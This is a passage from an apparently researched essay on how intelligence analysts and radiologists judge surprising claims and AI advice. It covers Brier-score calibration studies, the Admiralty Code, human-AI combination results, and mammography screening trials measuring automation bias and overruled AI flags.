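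In the second run, 13 hypotheses gained more than 0.2 in probability. The team found the top two notable but not immediately actionable, and chose the third, which was that lobular tumours have more active immune checkpoint genes than the more common ductal tumours. Doctors have tended to regard lobular tumours as poor candidates for immunotherapy. In Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's terms, the team wanted a finding that was both unexpected and actionable.

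The evidence they gathered for it is mixed. In a separate European group of patients, two checkpoint genes were slightly more active in 74 lobular tumours than in 696 ductal ones (median 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene, and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other). Both differences were only just statistically significant. In the laboratory, they found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it can't show that they attract more than ductal tumours do, because the comparison didn't include any ductal tumours.

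The finding was also less new than the model's surprise suggests. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already reported higher immune activity in one subtype of lobular cancer, using the same two collections of patients. A language model's surprise may therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge rather than in the field's.

Each hypothesis in the breast cancer project cost about 20 cents to generate and test, and took an oncologist about ten minutes to review. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), published by Ai2, which runs the system, reports that users generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in the system's first few months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person about four years of full-time work.

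Majumder and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and that some are probably wrong. They report follow-up tests for only one of the 13. None of the rule-mining studies checked whether the rules experts rejected held for new cases outside their data. Pazzani and colleagues came closest by testing their program on patients it hadn't seen, but those patients came from the same registry as the rest.

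## How accurately intelligence analysts and officials judge uncertain claims

The experts who rated machine-found rules seldom learned whether those rules held elsewhere. Intelligence analysts judge uncertain claims, such as whether an informant is telling the truth or whether one country is about to attack another, and later events prove many of their judgements right or wrong. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of judgements by analysts and national security officials with what turned out to be true. Most of these judgements came with a probability, which also shows how surprising the claim was to the person judging it. However, the studies don't measure whether people accepted the claims. An analyst who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true may still think it is worth checking.

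### The Brier score

Researchers usually score such probabilities with the Brier score. For each claim, they take the stated probability f, subtract the outcome o (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and square the result. The score is the average over all N claims:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A perfect judge scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into three parts:

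B = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is s(1 − s), where s is the share of all claims that are true, so it does not depend on the judge. Researchers calculate the other two parts by grouping the claims by the probability the judge gave them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that is true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and s. It measures the same skill as d′ on a different scale. The formula subtracts discrimination because lower Brier scores are better.

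Suppose 8 of 20 claims are true. Three judges sort the claims into the same two groups of ten, one they consider more likely to be true and one less likely. The first group contains six true claims and the second contains two. The three judges assign different probabilities to the groups. A fourth judge gives every claim a 40% chance of being true.

| Likelier group | Less likely group | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
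|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The judge who said 100% and 0% separated true claims from false ones as well as any other judge, but got a worse Brier score than the judge who couldn't tell them apart. So a bad Brier score doesn't prove that someone is bad at recognising true claims.

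### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave most forecasts a numerical probability. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

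The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, which is the variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Across all pairs of an event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2 under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts would have been more accurate if 75% had been changed to 90%, 90% to certainty and 10% to zero, with similar changes to the other values. This would have cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts' average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, so they didn't lean toward predicting that events would happen.

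These results cover only some of the analysts' work. Mandel and Barnes did not score explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, which made up about a quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. Explanations resemble scientific hypotheses more than forecasts do, and they are often harder to check. The study also left out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. This omission matters less, since including those forecasts with partial credit raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

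The analysts were also judging claims they had written themselves. Someone who reviews AI findings judges claims that a machine chose, including some she may never have considered.

### Survey answers from national security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 officials, about three-quarters of them serving military officers, at four military colleges and intelligence schools in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The survey collected 63,130 of these estimates.

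Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but they were so overconfident that their scores didn't reflect it.

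Overconfidence of this kind can lead an official to reject a true surprise and accept a plausible error, even if she handles the new evidence correctly. Suppose she gives a claim a 10% chance and then sees evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule takes her to 47%, so she may well still reject it. But if 32% of the claims she gives a 10% chance are true, she should be at 79%. Suppose she gives another claim a 90% chance and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false. She will still think it 75% likely, when the right figure is about 32%.

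The size of the effect depends on the questions, though. People who write quizzes may prefer facts with surprising answers, and a survey full of them would make anyone's 10% estimates look too low. Friedman found similar overconfidence in nearly every subset of questions he tried, but this preference could have affected all of them. We therefore can't assume that 32% of the AI findings an expert considers unlikely would also be true.

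### An experiment on false positives

The officials' estimates were off by 32 points at 90% and by 22 points at 10%. This could mean that they were too ready to believe statements, or only that the survey contained more false statements than true ones. To distinguish between these explanations, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite statements and randomly chose which one each official saw. For example, some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more.

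For each question, one group of officials judged a statement and another group judged its opposite, so the two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of the questions. This means the officials, on average, gave a statement a 55% chance when 50% was right. Too many false statements in the survey can't explain this, because each statement appeared with its opposite.

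Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they may tend to agree with what they are asked about. In either case, the officials leaned toward whichever claim they were asked about, whether or not it fitted their beliefs. This differs from the belief-fit view, and it might even make people more likely to accept a surprising claim. The total of 110% doesn't show whether the extra ten points went mainly to the likelier or the less likely statement in each pair.

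The tendency to accept plausible claims matters most when people judge one claim at a time. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to make centrifuges for enriching uranium. That was plausible, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman argues that analysts should estimate the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses together. If the probabilities have to add up to 100%, an analyst can't raise one without lowering another. Scientists could likewise rate an AI-written hypothesis alongside its rivals.

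### American reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, scored 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports of the kind policymakers read. Several agencies had agreed on each report. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who hadn't written them estimated the probability each forecast implied. Intelligence staff were also betting points on the same questions in an internal prediction market.

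The readers' interpretations were off by 42 points on average, and the market by 30. Of 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70%, only 8 happened, and of 22 at around 50%, only 2 did. The reports appeared to overstate the chances of most events, much as the officials in Friedman's study did.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers. They gave their own forecast just before saying what a report implied, and the two answers correlated at 0.52. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188, while their interpretations of the reports were less accurate, at 0.252. If the readers were guessing what vague sentences meant, the reports may have looked less accurate than they were.

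Two forecasts of the same event will usually be correlated even if neither person has seen the other's. A better test is to compare one reader's forecasts with a different reader's interpretations of the reports. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both answers came from the same reader. So the readers' own views probably did influence their interpretations, but less than the 0.52 figure suggests. The reports were also vague enough that, for 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more.

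In 37 cases, the study's readers moved their forecasts away from what they thought a report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecasts more accurate. Only 72 of the 153 changes toward a report did. Stastny and Lehner conclude that the readers could use a report's analysis to reject its forecast. But only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so lowering an estimate usually made it more accurate, whatever the reader's reason. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's.

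### Why the studies disagree

| | Mandel and Barnes | Friedman | Stastny and Lehner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Numbers in internal reports | Quick survey answers | Readers' interpretations of finished reports |
| Whose judgements | 15 analysts, with managers' review | 1,894 officials, mostly military | Groups of American analysts |
| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 | 0.252 |
| Main error | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Overestimating the chances of events |

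The Canadian analysts had time, expert colleagues and managers who reviewed their forecasts. They also had to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers, which Mandel and Barnes think made them cautious. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. He describes his results as a measure of intuition, and suggests that an organisation's procedures may correct or even overcorrect it. But the American reports had also gone through extensive review, so review can't be the whole explanation unless Mandel is right that the reports' scores are misleading.

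The difference between soldiers and civilians probably explains little of the gap between Friedman's results and the Canadian ones. Friedman found no significant difference between the two groups in his survey, although his civilians included diplomats as well as analysts. The type of question doesn't explain the gap either. Most of his questions were about current facts, while the Canadian analysts were making forecasts, but his survey also included about 2,500 forecasts, and the officials were even more overconfident about those.

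The same people can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of cities, before and after a training course. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure, but only 56% of the ranges did, averaged over the two tests. When they judged whether one city was larger than another, they were right about 12 percentage points more often than they expected.

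People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. The analysts judged about 80% of the city comparisons correctly before training, so those were fairly easy, and Friedman's questions were probably harder. The analysts who wrote the Canadian reports don't fit this pattern, because they were most underconfident about the hardest forecasts. They were also more underconfident when a forecast mattered more to policymakers. Both results make sense if they were protecting themselves against embarrassing mistakes.

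An expert's calibration in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how she will judge AI findings. A scientist might be cautious in a paper that colleagues will review but overconfident when she spends a minute on each of a hundred AI-generated hypotheses.

### How the Admiralty Code grades an isolated report

Intelligence services also have formal rules for judging claims. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter from A to E for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 5 for the credibility of its content. F means the officer can't judge the source, and 6 means the officer can't judge the content. The best number, 1, means other sources confirm the report. Under older NATO guidance, a report that contradicts earlier information or strongly conflicts with a target's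 usual behaviour gets a 5, for "improbable".

Suppose a navy has always kept its submarines in the north, and an informant with a good record correctly reports that it is secretly moving them south.

1. The officer grades the informant B, for "usually reliable".
2. She looks for another source that confirms the report. Nobody else has noticed the move, so she can't give it a 1.
3. She compares the report with what the navy normally does. It conflicts sharply, so she gives it a 5.
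4. She passes it on as B5 to an analyst, who sees an improbable claim and may set it aside.

The analyst may then have no reason to look for the second source that would have raised the grade. A false report that the submarines are still in the north would fit the usual pattern, and could get a 1 if two informants repeated the same rumour and the officer didn't realise it had a single origin.

The code is not unreasonable, since independent confirmation is good evidence and unexpected reports are probably false more often. The danger is that people will count the same doubt twice. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the submarines are moving, and the informant's report is eight times as likely if they are. She should end up at 47%. If she also treats the 5 as separate evidence against the claim, when the officer gave that grade only because the claim was unexpected, she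 in effect multiplies by her prior odds twice:

8 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 8/81, or a probability of about 9%

In the earlier formula, e + w·f > t, this corresponds to a weight w of 2 on fit with existing beliefs, whereas an ideal judge would use 1.

We don't know whether intelligence analysts tend to reject surprising claims that are correct and accept plausible ones that are wrong. In one experiment, researchers showed 74 Canadian and British analysts grades with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content's credibility, but not the reports the grades described. The analysts rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Reliable sources and credible content raised the ratings by similar amounts. When source and content grades conflicted most, the analysts thought that information graded E1 (confirmed, but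 from an unreliable source) was more likely to be accurate than information graded A5 (improbable, but from a completely reliable source). The difference was small, and there was none in two comparisons where the grades conflicted less.

The accuracy rating also best predicted whether the analysts said they would use the information. A low credibility grade could therefore keep a true report out of an assessment, even if it came from an excellent source. But 175 members of the public responded to the grades in much the same way as the analysts, and didn't rate E1 as significantly more accurate than A5. Because the experiment used no real reports, it couldn't measure how often true ones get low grades.

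Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, but they tend to pick matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3. Earlier research suggests that they use the source's reliability as a clue to whether the content is true. An officer who does this might give the submarine report a 2 because the informant is good, and so would not dismiss it. The same habit would make officers more likely to accept a plausible error from a trusted source or AI system.

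### What training changed

Friedman had 689 officials spend about two minutes on a lesson of roughly a page before taking the survey. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't get the lesson (lower is better). That is a real improvement, but they would still have scored better on average by answering 50% every time.

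Almost all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. The officials' average distance from 50% fell from 28 points to 23. Friedman advises officials to treat their 90% judgements as closer to 60%, and their 10% judgements as closer to 40%. This could reduce both kinds of error by making them less sure of plausible claims and more open to surprising ones. But it would have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because their 90% forecasts needed to move toward 100% and their 10% forecasts toward zero.

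The analysts Kelly and Mandel studied took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. It taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to test their confidence with bets. For instance, an analyst who says she is 80% sure has to choose between winning $1,000 if she is right and winning it on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure.

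After the course, the analysts were less confident on both kinds of question. This helped with the ranges, where they had been overconfident, but made them more underconfident about the city comparisons. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The course seems to have taught them to lower their confidence in general rather than to recognise when they knew something. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have other causes.

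Training may help more when it teaches people about what they are judging, as the lesson on AI-generated images did in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. About a third of the study's 32 analysts had no professional experience of digital forensics, so they may have had a lot to learn. Experts reviewing hypotheses in their own field would probably gain less from a short course.

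### Advice from AI systems

The accuracy scores above are all for people's own judgements or for reports written by other people. There is less evidence on what analysts do with advice from a machine. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants the same 50 media articles and randomly chose which participants could use an AI analysis tool. That design can show whether the tool helps. To test whether people reject the tool's correct but surprising claims, a study would need to record how they respond to each claim and whether it is true.

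A larger study, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, comes closer to measuring acceptance. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine's advice), especially when an attack could cause a lot of collateral damage, although many people fear automation bias in such systems.

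This reluctance isn't necessarily a mistake, since accepting a wrong recommendation could kill bystanders. To tell caution from bias, we would need to know how often the personnel rejected correct recommendations and how often they rejected wrong ones. Explanations from the system made them less averse to its recommendations and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about them. At MIT Solve, GPT-4's written reasons also made screeners agree with it more, but made them less likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

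## When people follow or override correct and incorrect AI advice

To count how often people reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, researchers need to know the right answer in every case. In medical diagnosis they often do, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows whether the patient had the disease.

In the clearest experiments, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. When her first answer differs from the AI's, her correct switching rate (the hit rate for advice) is how often she switches to the AI's answer when it is correct. Her correct holding rate is how often she keeps her own answer when it is correct and the AI's is wrong.

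Rejecting correct advice lowers the correct switching rate, and accepting wrong advice lowers the rate of correctly keeping one's own answer. Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. If she switches in 60 of those 70, her correct switching rate is high, at 86%. But if she keeps her answer in only 10 of the 30 cases where she was right, she ends up right 70 times, the same as if she had always followed the AI.

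### Losses where the AI was better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. A person nearly always made the final decision. On average, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

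The result depended on which of the two was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
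|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who overrules the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong. The final accuracy is therefore

AI's accuracy + share of cases where people rightly overruled it − share where they wrongly overruled it

The final accuracy was four points below the AI's, so in every hundred reviews people must have overruled correct advice four more times than wrong advice. Per hundred bird pictures, advice corrected nine more mistakes than it introduced.

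Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures fit that explanation. People who chose at random between their own answer and the AI's could never beat the better of the two, so those who scored 90% on the birds must have had some ability to tell which answer was right. But people could get the 69% seen on the hotel reviews by using the AI's answer a random 78% of the time and their own otherwise. The loss on the reviews therefore doesn't show that people rejected surprising advice in particular. They may have rejected advice more or less at random, which lowers accuracy when most of the advice is correct.

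Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments are old for AI research, and most of today's systems are stronger than the ones tested. If the pattern holds, people using better systems will more often be unable to tell which advice to reject.

### Why confidence doesn't settle a disagreement

Following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, can be less accurate than following either one alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate of the two, on any set of cases, it must in effect always follow the same one. The only exception is that it may follow the other when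 the other is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right.

A small example, built from the method in their proof, shows how this happens. A doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that 34 patients have a disease:

| Patients | Have the disease? | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Following the more confident one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
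| 3 | No | 40% | 80% | Wrong |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | Wrong |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | Right |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | Right |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Right |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Right |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each estimates a 40% chance of disease for five patients, two of whom are ill, and an 80% chance for fifteen, twelve of whom are ill. Each makes five mistakes when working alone and diagnosing the disease whenever the estimate is above 50%. Following whichever is more confident leads to six mistakes.

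Of all the patients the AI gives an 80% chance of being ill, 80% are ill. But none of those the doctor puts at 40% is ill. Calibration describes each judge separately, so it doesn't show the doctor who tends to be right when they disagree in a particular way. A hospital with records of past disagreements would learn that patients are healthy when the doctor says 40% and the AI says 80%, and would make no mistakes in these cases.

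In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the model or give up their own reading for the model's. They would also need to find out later which reading was correct.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that combining judgements usually fails. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions. Peng and colleagues note that if the doctor and the AI each report a probability and a Brier score measures the result, the average of the two probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate of them.

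### Who flagged the mammogram

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm produced some of the best figures on how experts treat AI findings in real work. Two radiologists and an AI program independently read each woman's mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for more tests. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared those decisions for 54,991 women according to which of the three had flagged the mammogram. The last column of the table below is the number of cancers found divided by the number of women flagged.

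| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer rate among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

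The radiologists recalled women three times as often when a colleague had raised the only flag as when the AI had, yet cancer was found twice as often after a flag from the AI. The difference in cancers found was larger when two readers agreed. Flags from two radiologists usually led to a recall but seldom to a cancer diagnosis. Flags from the AI and one radiologist led to fewer recalls, but cancer was found seven times as often.

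Some of the extra cancers were early ones that might never have caused harm. Counting only invasive cancers narrows the gap, but among recalled women, 13% of those flagged only by AI had invasive cancer, compared with 3% of those flagged only by radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

The cancer rates in the table are averages over the women who were recalled, so they don't show whether the radiologists should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. That depends on the risk of the women just below the cut-off. Suppose the radiologists recall everyone with at least a 3% chance of cancer. Among the AI-only women, 86 might have a 22% chance and the other 1,800 a 0.5% chance. Among the radiologist-only women, 263 might have a 3.4% chance and the rest 0.5%. The same cut-off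 would then produce exactly the recall rates and average cancer rates in the table, and recalling the other 1,800 AI-only women would uncover about nine cancers.

Dembrower's team raised the related possibility that the AI was responding to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* If so, the radiologists would have rejected its flags because they couldn't see anything wrong, rather than because they distrusted a machine. The trial can't separate these explanations, since nobody hid or varied the source of a flag.

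The study doesn't show how many of the women sent home had cancer, a gap that verification bias also leaves in other studies. If the 1,800 women flagged only by AI had cancer as often as the recalled women flagged only by a radiologist, about 61 of them would have had it. When the study was published in 2025, the team still planned to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

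Even without AI, some women sent home after such discussions turn out to have cancer. In a screening programme with two human readers, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women were more likely to have cancer later if a panel had discussed and dismissed their mammograms than if both readers had cleared them.

### Women the panels sent home

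*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) has the follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked. The researchers used old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, and already knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the next 39 months. They replaced the second radiologist's reading with a Google AI system's and had pairs of specialists settle the cases that would have gone to arbitration.

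Before arbitration, the AI and the first radiologist together flagged about a third of the cancers that the original screening had missed, while two radiologists flagged about a seventh. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. Afterward, the process with AI caught between 8% and 9% of those cancers, and the all-human process caught between 5% and 6%.

We can estimate from the paper's figures how the panels treated the AI's flags. The first two flag counts are calculated from the percentages of women whose mammograms the AI had marked.

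| What the woman turned out to have | AI flags | Flags the panels overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the original screening found | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer diagnosed later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The middle row comes closest in this literature to a set of true surprises, because the AI correctly flagged women whom the original screening had cleared. The panels overruled those flags as often as they overruled false ones, so their d′ within this group was about zero. The contrast with the first row partly reflects how the rows are defined, since other radiologists had already detected the first row's cancers.

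The AI's flags were also less accurate than they appear in the table. Among the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In those cases, a panel that judged the marked spot harmless was right about the spot, even though the woman had cancer. The panels often had information the AI didn't use. For three-quarters of the overruled cancers, they had an earlier mammogram, and a suspicious patch that has looked the same for three years is less likely to be cancer.

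Judged by Stockholm's recall decisions, the London panels should perhaps have recalled many more women. The panels overruled about 2,400 AI flags in total, and 93 of the women whose flags they overruled (3.9%) had cancer. In Stockholm, radiologists recalled 263 women based on a single colleague's flag, and 3.4% had cancer. The comparison is rough because the London count includes cancers that a recall might not have found at the time. Recalling all the London women would also have meant further tests for about 25 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

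The specialists were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the cancers where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. The system drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores, and Warren and colleagues think confidence figures and better explanations might help. The experiments that Vaccaro's team pooled offer little evidence that either would help much.

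Examining some of the women whom radiologists have cleared is a better test than getting a second opinion on the same image. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that did this. An AI tool scored mammograms that radiologists had judged clear, and the team invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to take part, then randomly chose which of them would get an MRI scan.

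Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports the main results for 1,315 women. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without an MRI scan had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women offered the scan. That is about one case avoided for every 47 women assigned to MRI.

This is strong evidence that an AI can find risk in images that experts consider normal, and that acting on it helps. But the radiologists judged the mammograms before the tool selected anyone, so it isn't evidence that they had rejected the AI's advice. The women also got a more sensitive test, whereas the London panels had to decide from mammograms, earlier images and the AI's marks, which may not contain enough information to distinguish the 105 true flags from the 3,124 false ones.

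Panels do accept some surprising findings of this sort. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, people re-examined mammograms that the AI had flagged after the usual readings, and found additional cancers with few or no unnecessary recalls. Most of these cancers were invasive, and nearly half measured 10 mm or less.

### False reassurance and false alarms

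Automation bias is the opposite mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both in mammography. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later while a camera tracked their eyes. The team had chosen the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

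| What the AI did | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Readers who caught it (median sensitivity) | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a healthy breast | Readers who correctly passed it (median specificity) | 21% | 39% |

The results for missed cancers fit the view that experts accept plausible errors. Fewer than 1% of the women in the London sample had a cancer that screening found, so an unmarked mammogram matches what a reader normally expects. The readers accepted that reassurance when it was false, but they got better at dismissing the AI's false alarms. They also looked less actively at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47, though such a small change can hardly explain the whole drop.

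Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team's explanation that readers reviewed the false marks more quickly and superficially. But both changes in the table would also appear if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first, and no comparison group read the cases twice without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers call the experiment a pilot and ask for caution.

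*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists also followed wrong positive advice. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
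|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists somewhat, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They had less reason to resist than Taib's readers did, because a suggested category is a complete answer, while a mark on a healthy breast only shows the reader where to look. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and it is not obviously a bias to trust a source with that record.

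Bad advice has also done harm in other experiments. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. Such experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give, so the balance of benefit and harm may be quite different in ordinary use.

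In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, there was no sign that AI-supported screening increased interval cancers, which are cancers that turn up between screenings. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could be chance, and 29% more cancers found at screening with AI. If false reassurance from AI did as much harm in everyday screening as in Taib's test, interval cancers might have increased.

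### Advice that contradicts a first opinion

None of these studies measured how surprised readers were. The closest substitutes are experiments that control whether the advice agrees with what a clinician already thinks, but these are few and small.

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heat map of the image areas that had influenced it. The researchers deliberately made the advice discordant in some cases. Without heat maps, automation bias (deferring to the AI) appeared in 36.1% of those cases, and anchoring bias, which generally means sticking too closely to a first impression, appeared in 33.9%. Because the same six people showed both biases at similar rates, a general liking or dislike of AI can't explain both.

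Heat maps cut both rates roughly in half, to about 17%, though the exact percentages are unreliable with only six participants. GPT-4's written reasons didn't help in this way at MIT Solve. Heat maps may have helped because a radiologist can check them against the image.

Confirmation bias can also cause harm when the doctor and the AI agree. If a doctor is leaning toward the wrong diagnosis and the AI suggests the same one, she becomes more confident and stops looking. She has accepted a plausible error, but neither the switching rate nor the holding rate includes this case, because both cover only disagreements. An experimenter could measure the effect by recording how sure the doctor is before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, and whether she orders another test.

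In ScreenTrustCAD, agreement between the AI and a radiologist raised the recall rate from 4.6% to 38.6%. Those flags also led to nearly ten times as many cancers being found per 1,000. Agreement was therefore a very good clue, and the higher recall rate doesn't look like confirmation bias. Oddly, radiologists were swayed much more by agreement among themselves, even though it led to far fewer cancers being found.

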